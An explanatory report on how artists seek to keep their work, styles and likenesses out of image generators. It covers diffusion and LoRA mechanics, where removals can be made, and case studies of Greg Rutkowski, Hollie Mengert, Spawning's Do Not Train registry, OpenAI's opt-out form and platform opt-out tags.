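# Artist opt-outs and the removal of styles and likenesses from image generators

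## What is asked for, and where in an image generator it can be done

An image generator makes pictures from a text prompt, often with an uploaded picture as well. Two of the best known, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, reached the public in 2022. Their developers had trained them on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, including the work of living artists who had never agreed to it. Users soon found that adding an artist's name to a prompt made the result look somewhat like that artist's work, and the practice became common. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25.5 percent of 10,000 randomly selected Midjourney prompts named at least one artist.

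Since then, artists, performers and estates have asked the companies to stop. "Stop" can mean several things, and a company can fully grant one of them without granting the others.

### Four requests, and the law behind them

Orla Vennick, an invented illustrator, paints harbour towns at night in brown ink and pale green wash. She sells prints on a website that also shows a photograph of her.

Vennick may ask a company not to train on her works. This request concerns what goes into the generator, and the company could ignore it without ever producing a picture that resembles hers. She may ask it not to reproduce her works, so that nobody can generate a particular ferry scene or something close enough to pass for it. She may ask it not to imitate her style, the recognisable manner her pictures share. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes this as closer to re-rendering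 than to copying. The user supplies a new subject, such as a tram or a dog, and the generator renders it in her style. Or she may ask the company not to depict her. Her likeness, meaning her recognisable face, body or voice, is separate from her art, and the copyright in a photograph of her may well belong to the photographer.

Copyright protects works, not style. The American statute excludes ideas, methods and procedures, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* adds that in most cases an artist's style is hard to define apart from a particular work. A picture "in the style of" Vennick can still infringe if it repeats protectable elements of one of her pictures, and trademark or unfair-competition law may help her against a seller who passes off imitations as hers. The Office declined, for now, to recommend adding style to a federal law on digital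 replicas.

Likeness falls under publicity, privacy or personality rights, which vary by country. In the United States these are mostly state laws, and the publicity laws typically cover only commercial uses. A federal bill against unlicensed deepfakes cleared a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). In October 2026, Denmark's government introduced a bill against sharing lifelike imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. The bill would allow satire and parody, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It still needed parliament's approval when it was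 introduced.

### How a name becomes an instruction

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it makes an image by removing noise in steps, guided by the prompt. Training runs the process the other way. Software takes a captioned picture and adds random noise to it, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable is left. In the standard description, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, also give, each step turns a picture xₜ₋₁ into a slightly noisier picture xₜ:

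xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here ε is fresh random noise and βₜ is a small number that sets how much of it goes in. If βₜ were 0.01 throughout, each step would keep about 99.5 percent of the previous picture's signal, and after 1,000 steps less than 1 percent of the original would remain. (Stable Diffusion does this to a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computing.)

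The network then receives a noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training software compares the estimate with the noise it actually added and adjusts the network's weights to make the next estimate slightly closer. The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to produce images. The software repeats this process over an enormous number of pictures. To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise it estimates, step by step. It does not look up stored pictures, although models do memorise some of their training images closely enough to reproduce them.

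The network learns from captions how words should affect its estimate of the noise. If many noisy training pictures have "Orla Vennick" in the caption, a network that connects the name with brown line and green wash will estimate the noise better than one that does not, so training strengthens the connection without anyone programming it. When a user later types the name, many systems estimate the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. A word with a modest effect on the estimate can therefore have a large effect on the picture.

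The text encoder turns words into numbers that the image network can use. In many of the early systems, the encoder came from CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, according to *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024). CLIP learned to give matching texts and images similar numbers. *Bridging Text and Image for Artist Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (2024) compared CLIP's numbers for artists' names with its numbers for paintings and found a strong correlation between artists and their own work. An encoder can therefore link a name to a look before the image network has trained on any pictures. The ability to draw that look is stored in the image network's weights.

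Where a style sits in those weights depends on the model and the artist, so a developer who wants to remove one artist's style can't count on finding it in a single place. In one type of image network, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) traced style in most cases to a single early layer. In PixArt-α, a diffusion model with a different architecture, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) localised the styles of about 80 percent of the artists tested in as few as four blocks of the network, but needed around twelve for Van Gogh's.

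An artist's name is also only one way to get a style. Su and colleagues measured how much an artist's name changed the pictures from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, using a similarity score on which identical pictures get 1. Pictures made with and without the name scored 0.571 when the prompts were short and 0.738 when they were long and detailed, so the name mattered less in detailed prompts. In two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, they found that artists' names often did little or nothing, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. They add that those models may still produce the style if the user describes it. This matters for Vennick, whose style can be described with ordinary words such as "ink", "wash" and "harbours".

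Some image generators don't use diffusion. The one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 builds a picture from a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence, according to the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025). It still has training data, weights and prompts, so most of what follows applies to it too.

### Five places to make a removal

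*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes generative AI as a supply chain that runs from creative works through datasets and models to prompts and outputs. A company can intervene at several points along this chain. How long an intervention lasts depends largely on who runs the model. A hosted service, such as Midjourney, runs only on its owner's computers, so the owner can filter every request. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion.

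The earliest place to act is the dataset, which the developer controls. Vennick can only signal her wishes, for instance by adding a file to her website to ask crawlers to stay away or, in the European Union, by making a rights reservation, which has legal force. These signals often fail. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection for training image models. If a developer does leave her pictures out, the removal applies to both hosted and open-weight models, and no other measure satisfies a request not to train.

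However, the removal has to happen before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can cleanly find and delete one picture's contribution to a finished model's weights. The reliable method is to train a new model without the picture, which is often prohibitively expensive. The removal also doesn't bind anyone else. The next developer may include her work, and anyone who has an open-weight model can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of her prints.

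Even a thorough dataset removal leaves ways to imitate Vennick's work. Copies of her pictures sit on shop pages and pinboards she does not control, and other painters may work in a similar style. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs of him, from Disney World for instance, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produced a recognisable likeness. An obscure illustrator like Vennick leaves fewer traces than Mickey Mouse, so removal should work better for her. But a user can still describe her style in words or, where the generator accepts pictures, upload one of her prints for it to imitate.

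A developer who has already trained on her work can alter the weights instead. This is usually called concept erasure, and it changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style, person or object. Bogen and colleagues class such edits as suppression rather than removal, because they make an output less likely but don't guarantee that the model cannot produce it. The edit does not satisfy a request not to train, because her pictures were already used in training. On a hosted service, the edit lasts as long as the company runs the edited model. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish an edited version, but the earlier one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it, and users can fine-tune the new one. Edits can also affect styles they were not meant to change. Suppressing Vennick's harbours might make the model worse at producing the styles of other ink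 painters, who did not ask for this.

Prompt refusal takes far less work. The operator of a hosted service puts "Orla Vennick" on a list, and the service rejects any request that contains the name. The operator can reverse this in a minute, and users may never learn that it happened. Refusal offers little for open-weight models. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) makes clear that the filter belongs to the software around the model, and people who run the model themselves can leave that software out. On a hosted service, the list stops requests that name the artist, which are probably most of them. It does not stop a prompt that describes brown ink and green wash instead, and *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* notes that rewording can defeat filters that match surface text. Hutiri and colleagues would have the service assume that every rightsholder has opted out, and check each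 request against the conditions under which a particular one has agreed. Vennick might then allow classroom use and refuse advertising.

The operator can also check the finished image before the user sees it. This suits requests not to reproduce particular works, since software can compare a new picture with a library of known ones, and requests not to depict someone, since software can match faces. But to block Vennick's ferry scene or her face, the service must keep some record of them, even though she asked the company to forget her.

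Style is harder to check. Su and colleagues built a test set of 1.95 million generated images to see whether software could tell, from the picture alone, which of 110 artists the prompt had named. Trained classifiers did well on artists they had already seen but had the most trouble with images from prompts that combined several artists. A filter that uses such a classifier would work better for famous painters than for Vennick. Copyright law doesn't provide a sharper test, because it has no formula for deciding whether two works are legally "substantially similar".

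Like a prompt filter, an output filter works on a hosted service for as long as the operator keeps it on, but a person who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. Once someone posts the image, the platform can take it down whichever kind of generator made it, though someone can post it again. Likeness law mostly targets posted images. The Danish bill is meant to make technology companies remove unlawful deepfakes quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), and the U.S. Copyright Office likewise recommended liability for distributing a replica to the public, not for making one in private. If parliament passes the Danish bill, someone in Vennick's position in Denmark could get a fake video of herself removed, but the model that made it would not change.

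The remaining place is outside the generator, on websites that distribute add-on models. These include LoRAs, small files that a user trains cheaply on a few pictures and attaches to an open-weight model. A user can make one that reproduces Vennick's style from her prints, or her face from enough photographs. The site's operator decides whether the file stays up. Taking it down has no effect on hosted services that accept no outside files. For open-weight models, a takedown makes the file harder to find but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, any of which may reappear on another site. The add-on would work even if the base model's developer had fully honoured Vennick's opt-out and never trained on her work.

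## Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints wizards, dragons and castles in a style strongly influenced by classical painting. He has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. By September 2022, a few weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked over 10 million of the generator's images and prompts, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

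Estimates of how often prompts named Rutkowski vary widely. Lexica's figures put his share at roughly 1 percent of all prompts. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* reports that he accounted for 9.58 percent of the prompts that named anyone in DiffusionDB, a large collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found his name, including misspellings, in 41.06 percent of 72,980 prompts, which is hard to accept as representative of ordinary use. Still, no other living artist seems to have been named nearly as often.

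Rutkowski's name became common in prompts partly through bad luck and partly through his own diligence. Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, had offered his name as an example prompt. He had also posted many good-quality images on the portfolio site ArtStation, with English descriptions that help people who use screen readers. Such descriptions also make excellent training captions. People soon began using his name to mean "make this look good", so many of them may not have wanted his style in particular.

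Rutkowski thought at first that the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found pictures he hadn't made. He told MIT Technology Review that he didn't blame people for typing his name, but that in a year he probably wouldn't be able to find his own work online. That autumn he and other artists asked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to remove their work from its models, according to Harrison Dupré in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

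Stability AI had no procedure for such requests. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband's painting career, said she had emailed the company with the same request and received no answer. The company's chief technology officer told artists to contact LAION, the German nonprofit that had compiled the training images.

### What Stability AI took out

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, and users soon noticed that putting Rutkowski's name in a prompt no longer reproduced his style. "What did you do to greg," one asked on Discord, according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). Others complained that the company had "nerfed" the model, which was also worse at generating nudity and photographs of celebrities. Some users liked the new version and found it better at following prompts. A few pointed out that anyone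 who preferred the old version could still use it.

Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted the artists' pictures from its training data. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* said, without citing evidence, that the company had kept the pictures but removed famous modern artists' names from the captions.

Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, denied both accounts. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," he told The Verge. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he attributed the change to a new text encoder. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data. Mostaque wrote that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not.

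The documents from the time fit his account. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced the new encoder and a filter against adult content but did not mention artists. The release notes on GitHub, *Stable Diffusion 2.0* (2022), add that the company kept the image network the same size as in version 1.5 but trained it from scratch.

A change of encoder can have this effect because the image network works only from the encoder's numbers. If OpenAI's encoder was trained on a lot of dramatic fantasy art paired with Rutkowski's name, its numbers for the name already pointed towards that kind of picture, and the image network needed few examples of its own to learn the rest. An encoder that rarely encountered the name in training produces much less informative numbers. The image network then has to learn the connection almost entirely from its own captioned pictures, which may be too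 few. The image networks of both versions were trained on LAION's pictures, so if Mostaque was right about how few artists LAION's data held, much of version 1's ability to imitate Rutkowski must have come from OpenAI's encoder.

A user could not have told these explanations apart by typing Rutkowski's name, because deleting his paintings, stripping the captions or changing the encoder would each result in a fantasy picture with little of his style. But if the paintings stayed in the training data, the image network may still be able to produce that style when a user describes it in other words. Only deleting the paintings would have met a request not to train on them.

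Some independent evidence supports the encoder explanation. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of an artist's work a model must be trained on before it can imitate the style. They generated 1,000 images for each of several hundred artists, used software to compare them with the artists' real work, and looked for the point at which the resemblance jumped. For modern artists, that point came at about 198 training pictures in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at 241 in version 2.1, an update of 2.0 with the same new encoder. For classical artists it rose from 112 to 185, and for celebrities' faces from 364 to 527.

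Verma and colleagues suspect that the encoder made the difference. They compared five releases of version 1, all with OpenAI's encoder, and found almost the same threshold for politicians' faces in each. This gives their explanation some support, but version 2.1 also trained on a different collection, filtered by Stability AI, so some of the pictures they counted may never have reached the model. Their result is stronger evidence against the claim that Stability AI stripped artists' names from captions. If the company had removed modern artists' names altogether, version 2.1 should have done poorly at imitating any of them by name, however many of their pictures it had trained on.

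The adult-content filter may have removed some of Rutkowski's own paintings even if, as Mostaque said, there was "no specific filtering of artists". Two weeks after the release, Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had wrongly rejected many harmless pictures and drastically cut the number of people in the data. The company loosened the filter, trained the model further and announced that version 2.1 was much better at art styles and brought back "many of the old prompts". The encoder had not changed, so part of what users lost in November was probably due to the filter or to too little training.

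Stability AI removed adult images, an unknown number of harmless ones and OpenAI's encoder, but there is no good evidence that it removed Rutkowski's work. Press accounts that described his style as "gone" were roughly right about what users saw, but that didn't mean that he had got what he asked for. Harrison Dupré presents the change as a response to Rutkowski's concerns, but adds that it fell short of taking his work out of the training data.

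The company's motive is less clear. Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked whether he was trying to head off lawsuits. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume he was. A company can choose an encoder for its quality and also welcome the side effects. Mostaque said that later versions would let artists opt out.

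### Putting the style back

Mostaque also compared the new model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings, and said that anyone who wanted the artists back would need to fine-tune the model to include them. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected that only companies could afford to do this.

In 2023 a developer called Lykon trained a replacement for Rutkowski's style and posted it on Civitai, a website where people share models. Lykon wrote in the description that the artist's name had been among the most used in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was "mostly gone", so training a replacement seemed a good idea. Lykon added that the result "isn't perfect but it's close enough."

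Lykon's file was a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The method is cheap because it leaves the original model alone and learns a small correction to it. An image network consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Take one with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and call it W. It turns a list of 1,024 numbers, x, into a new list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every entry in W, and there are 1,048,576 of them. With LoRA, W stays fixed, and the training software learns two thin matrices instead: A, with 8 rows and 1,024 columns, and B, with 1,024 rows and 8 columns. The adapted network then computes

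Wx + BAx

A reduces the 1,024 numbers in x to 8, called the rank, and B expands those 8 back to 1,024. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added together. But A and B together hold only 8 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 8 = 16,384 numbers, about 1.6 percent as many as W. B normally starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

This saving limits BA to pushing the output in 8 independent directions, whereas a full set of changes to W could push it in 1,024. Eight is often enough for a style, because the model can already draw a dragon, a cliff and a shaft of light, and the add-on only has to change how it draws them.

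During training, the software needs extra memory for every number it adjusts. A LoRA adjusts so few that training can fit on a good home graphics card, although the computer still has to run the whole model and the training time doesn't fall to 1.6 percent. The saving in storage is larger. At two bytes per number, A and B take up 32 kilobytes and W takes up 2 megabytes. If the same ratio held throughout a 4-gigabyte model, the add-on would be about 62 megabytes, small enough to download in seconds. Its creator doesn't need to share the model, because everyone who wants the add-on already has a copy.

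Demand for Rutkowski's style continued. He told the BBC's *AI* in 2023 that people had used his name as a prompt more than 400,000 times since September 2022. In *Civiverse* (2024), a study of prompts on Civitai, his name was consistently among the most popular between September 2023 and April 2024, appearing in roughly 0.5 to 1.1 percent of prompts. That is close to his share on Lexica before version 2.0. Some of those users were presumably still running models built on version 1, where his name still worked.

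### Hollie Mengert

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, apparently wasn't famous enough for the original model to have learned her name, as it had Rutkowski's. In the autumn of 2022, before version 2.0 came out, she found out from an email that a stranger on Reddit had trained a model to imitate her style. Baio (2022) interviewed both her and the Reddit user for *Invasive Diffusion*.

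The stranger was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comic books and had struggled to get a consistent style out of Stable Diffusion. He didn't know Mengert's work, but he had been helping another user who was trying to copy it with little success, so he chose a better set of 32 illustrations and trained the model himself. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented computer and cost less than $2.

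Kalu used DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique Google had announced that August. Google's researchers withheld their code for fear of misuse, but an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a working version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later. Baio tried it on 30 photographs of himself, which took 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents. Kalu's result was a complete altered model, unlike a LoRA.

Thirty-two pictures is far fewer than the 200 or so that Verma and colleagues found a model needs to learn a modern artist's style in its original training. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the original training scatters an artist's pictures among billions of others, while fine-tuning repeats the same few dozen many times. Being rare in the training data therefore offers an artist like Mengert very little protection.

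Mengert told Baio that the model felt "invasive" and that she would have refused if anyone had asked. She couldn't have agreed for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. She also didn't think the model was very good. She said it could reproduce brush textures and colours, but not the expressions and relatable characters that she regards as the point of her work. Having her name on the model bothered her most, because she would have had some distance from anything weird that people made with an anonymous one.

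When Baio passed this on, Kalu called it "fair enough". He said he had used her name because he did not want to seem to be hiding whose work it was. Two minutes later he renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. The weights stayed online, and the instructions on Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, still included a phrase containing her name for users to type. Two days after that, he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

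### The case for copying, and the replies

Kalu's main defence was that nobody can copyright a style and that a court would probably find the training to be fair use, because the model makes new images and doesn't store the old ones. He may turn out to be right about the law, and artists have since taken related claims to court. But to make his model he needed 32 actual pictures, some of which belonged to Disney and Penguin Random House. A commenter on Baio's article made much the same point, that the person training the model depends on other people's property whether or not any of it remains in the weights.

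Kalu also argued on Reddit that people who used Stable Diffusion but objected to his model were making an arbitrary distinction, since Stable Diffusion had also been trained on artists' work without permission. The argument has some merit, and many artists would agree that both are wrong. But his model was built to stand in for one artist, while a general model draws a little on each of a very large number. Kalu partly conceded this to Baio, saying that the case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

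He also argued that the technology was inevitable, with Adobe and Microsoft adding image generators to their products. Image generators may be inevitable, but that doesn't mean anyone had to make one from Mengert's pictures and put her name on it. How quickly he renamed it suggests that he had some choice.

The developer, Lykon, wanted to preserve Rutkowski's style and told the website Decrypt that having "an accurate immortal depiction" of it was in everyone's best interest. It is difficult to see how it was in Rutkowski's. He had complained that imitations were burying his real work, and more accurate ones make that problem worse. According to the BBC, even he would struggle to tell some of the imitations from his own paintings.

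Lykon promised to take the file down if Rutkowski asked. This is more than many developers offered, but it is another opt-out, so the artist still has to find each new copy and write to whoever made it. Harrison Dupré called the episode "wildly uncool" and pointed out that, even if this file were removed, Rutkowski could not stop somebody else from making another.

Users angry about version 2.0 mostly talked about freedom and losing a tool they liked. The best reply came from The Algorithmic Bridge, which argued that if the generator was worthless without "in the style of" prompts, then the artists had been right about how much of its value came from their work.

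Rutkowski's name remains the standard example of the practice, and Su and colleagues opened their 2025 paper on artist names with it. In June 2026, Creative Bloq's *While AI rips of this artist's work, he still uses traditional media* featured the fantasy scenes he still paints with traditional materials on very large canvases.

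## Have I Been Trained and the Do Not Train registry

Mostaque's promise that artists could opt out of later versions relied on another company's website. Mat Dryhurst and his wife, the musician Holly Herndon, founded Spawning in September 2022 to build tools that give artists some control over training data. Its first tool, Have I Been Trained, let anyone search the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. In December Spawning announced that artists could also use the site to keep their work out of Stable Diffusion 3, and that Stability AI would honour their requests, according to VentureBeat. Spawning calls the resulting list the Do Not Train Registry.

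### How the registry worked

LAION-5B, the collection from which Stability AI took its training pictures, is essentially a table with 5.8 billion rows, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains. Each row contains the web address of one image file, a caption and a few scores, such as the probability that the picture has a watermark, but not the picture itself. LAION compiled the table by extracting image links from Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages. To train on it, a developer runs a program that downloads each picture from the server that stores it.

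Artists can't tell from a table of links whether it includes their work, so Have I Been Trained showed them the pictures and let them select their own to add to the registry. At first, Spawning reviewed every claim by hand, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

Spawning later offered other ways to opt out, and its *One Size Does Not Fit All* compares them. Website owners could register a whole domain by sending an email from an official address, and the registration also covered anything they added to the site later. They could instead put an ai.txt file on the site, which any developer can read without consulting Spawning. A browser extension let people register single files on websites they didn't own.

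Developers received the list through an API, which lets one program query another. Spawning also gave them a free software package, Data Diligence, that checks each address just before download and skips those whose owners have objected. According to *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), Spawning also sent its lists to LAION, which agreed to remove the images from its dataset. Anyone who had already downloaded an earlier copy would still have had the removed entries.

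The timing of the check was central to the design. A crawler reads robots.txt, the file where a site can ask crawlers to stay away, when it collects a page, but the developer may download the pictures months or years later. LAION's table doesn't record the page where each link appeared, so the developer can't easily go back and check. An artist who changed her robots.txt file in 2023 would not have affected a table LAION finished in 2022. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues that developers should therefore check at the time of training, when it is also clear what the data is for.

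LAION's own opt-out procedure was much cruder. *LAION-5B* (2022) advised people to ask the website hosting a picture to delete it, which would break the link, or to ask LAION to remove its row from the dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examined personal information in such datasets, called the opt-out "not very meaningful" because individuals had to find their own data first.

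### One picture, many addresses

Suppose Orla Vennick's picture of a night ferry appears on her own website, in a shop that sells her prints, on a stranger's pinboard and in a newspaper's review of her exhibition. Each copy is a separate file with its own address, and each may have its own row in LAION-5B. If she registers her domain, a developer who consults the registry will skip the copy on her website and download the other three.

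The artist can also opt out the other three copies of her ferry picture if she finds them. The search tool only shows pictures that are already in LAION-5B, and the browser extension only helps if she knows where to look. If someone saves the picture tomorrow and posts it on a fifth site, that copy will have a new address and won't be opted out.

Registering an artist's domain may not protect all the images on her own website. Some sites store their images on a separate delivery network with a different address, and Spawning warns that domain registration doesn't cover those. If a blogger embeds her file rather than saving a copy, her opt-out still applies because the downloading program fetches the file from her server.

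Mostaque saw the problem when the scheme was announced. "What if your image is on a news site?" he asked on Twitter.

An opt-out that applied to the picture itself would solve this, but Spawning said there was no effective way to register one. Software can recognise near-identical pictures, but a developer would have to download every file before comparing it with the registered works. The artist's wishes could instead be written into the file, so that every copy includes them. Spawning tested one common kind of label for this and found that X and Pinterest removed it from pictures posted there.

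The problem can also arise within a single platform. Girdwood reported in *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists* (September 2026) that Pinterest would train generative models on pictures users had already uploaded. Pinterest has an opt-out, but Girdwood argued that re-pins, the copies other users save to their own boards, make it ineffective for artists.

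### Eighty million opt-outs

The opt-out deadline for Stable Diffusion 3 was 3 March 2023. A few days later Spawning announced how many artworks had been opted out. Most accounts put the number at about 80 million, although HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes the founders as saying 78 million. Just over 40,000 of the opt-outs came through the search tool, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came from platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. Since the 40,000 figure counts artworks, presumably far fewer artists used the tool.

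By August the total had doubled. Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, told the US Senate that the company would honour over 160 million opt-out requests (Brooks, 2023, *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*).

| | Opt-outs | Share of the March total | Share of the 2.3 billion pictures used for Stable Diffusion | Share of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
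| Search tool, March 2023 | 40,000 | 0.05% | 0.002% | 0.0007% |
| Platforms and large rightsholders, March 2023 | 79 million | 99.95% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Total, August 2023 | 160 million | – | 7.0% | 2.8% |

The shares given for opted-out images in Stable Diffusion's training data are probably too high, because Stability AI trained on only part of LAION-5B. People could opt out any image in the full dataset, so some opt-outs must have been for images the company never used. The August total may also include files that were never in LAION-5B.

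Even so, 3 percent of the dataset could be a much larger share of the images that matter to illustrators, because LAION-5B is full of product photographs and other pictures that are not art. But Shutterstock is mainly a library of stock photographs, so many of the 79 million images were probably not by artists like Vennick. Without a breakdown of the total, it is impossible to say how much of the world's illustration the registry covered.

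### What became of the promise

Stability AI committed at least three times to honouring the requests. In December 2022 the commitment covered Stable Diffusion 3. Mostaque added that he saw "no legal reason" for it, a view that European copyright law may not support, and was curious how models trained on different datasets would compare. In May 2023, Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) told the US House of Representatives that the company would honour the requests in "upcoming releases". In August Brooks promised the Senate the same for "upcoming training".

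Brooks wrote that developers should screen their data for opt-outs. He was less definite about letting others check the data, describing independent auditing as one way to help people scrutinise datasets but adding that developers might choose to keep theirs closed.

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. In the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, the company wrote that it had trained the model on 1 billion images, using "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". It had then fine-tuned the model on 30 million images chosen for quality and 3 million examples of people's preferences. The card's section on training data doesn't mention opt-outs.

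"Filtered" could mean that Stability AI removed every picture in the registry, or that it removed only pornography, as it had for version 2.0. An outsider could check by comparing the registry with a list of the training images' addresses, but the card doesn't provide one. Typing artists' names into the model wouldn't settle the question, just as it didn't for Rutkowski's style in version 2.0.

The training data for the next version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, was no easier to check. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) calls Stability AI's description of the data vague, and suggests that developers have become secretive because they and LAION have faced scrutiny. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, lists the size and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". Stability AI may well have kept its promise, but the artists who relied on it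 have no way of knowing.

The registry seems to be dormant. An undated catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, describes the public site as under maintenance and lists no update after September 2025. A companion entry, *Spawning Data Diligence*, dates the last release of Spawning's package for developers to October 2024. The company had meanwhile started another project, which Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* presents as a way to find training data that doesn't infringe copyright. That project helps developers who want to avoid the dispute, but does little for an artist who wants to register an objection at the end of 2026.

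### OpenAI's form and the platforms' tags

Spawning had hoped that artists would register once and every developer would use the same list. OpenAI instead introduced its own form in the autumn of 2023, around the time it released the image generator DALL-E 3. Artists had to upload and describe each image they wanted excluded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* (2023). The request applied only to future models.

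Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on *The Hunger Games*, estimated that OpenAI's opt-out process would take him months to complete and decided not to try. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called it "ridiculous" to ask artists for copies of their work so that OpenAI could avoid training on it. OpenAI said it was still evaluating the process and wouldn't disclose how many people had completed it.

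The form had one possible advantage over Spawning's registry, because a company that has the picture itself, rather than its web address, could use software to search its whole dataset for copies. If OpenAI did this, it might have found both the shop's and the newspaper's copies of Vennick's ferry from one upload. But she would have had to trust OpenAI to run the search, and then repeat the process with every other developer.

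Art platforms could act for many artists at once. DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site, introduced a "noai" label in November 2022. The site selects the label by default, according to its *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, and its server attaches the label to each file it sends. Spawning notes that img2dataset, the program developers most often use to download AI image datasets, respects these labels unless the user changes a setting. The label is lost when someone saves a picture and posts it elsewhere.

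ArtStation added a similar tag a month later but left it off by default. In *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022), ArtStation said artists should be free to decide for themselves. Most people never change a default setting, which weakens an argument that otherwise sounds reasonable.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and worked out who had set each opt-out from AI training. When a company that builds or hosts websites switched the opt-out on for its customers, between 60 and 95 percent of their sites had it. When customers had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1 percent did. On Squarespace, which sells ready-made websites, the share was 0.19 percent.

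Most of these sites are unrelated to art, and many are online shops. Artists care more about AI training than the average shopkeeper does, so uptake of ArtStation's switch was probably above 2 percent. It is also impossible to tell which of the owners covered by a default would have objected. Still, a gap this large suggests that a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that the rest don't mind.

ArtStation changed its default almost four years later, after Epic Games sold it in August 2026 to KitBash, which runs platforms for 3D art. In September, KitBash switched NoAI on for all new projects and for existing ones, as 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports. Artists who want to allow training can switch it off. ArtStation also began working with Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, to block known AI crawlers while still allowing ordinary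 search engines, so that studios can find portfolios. It admitted that nothing can completely prevent the scraping of public artwork.

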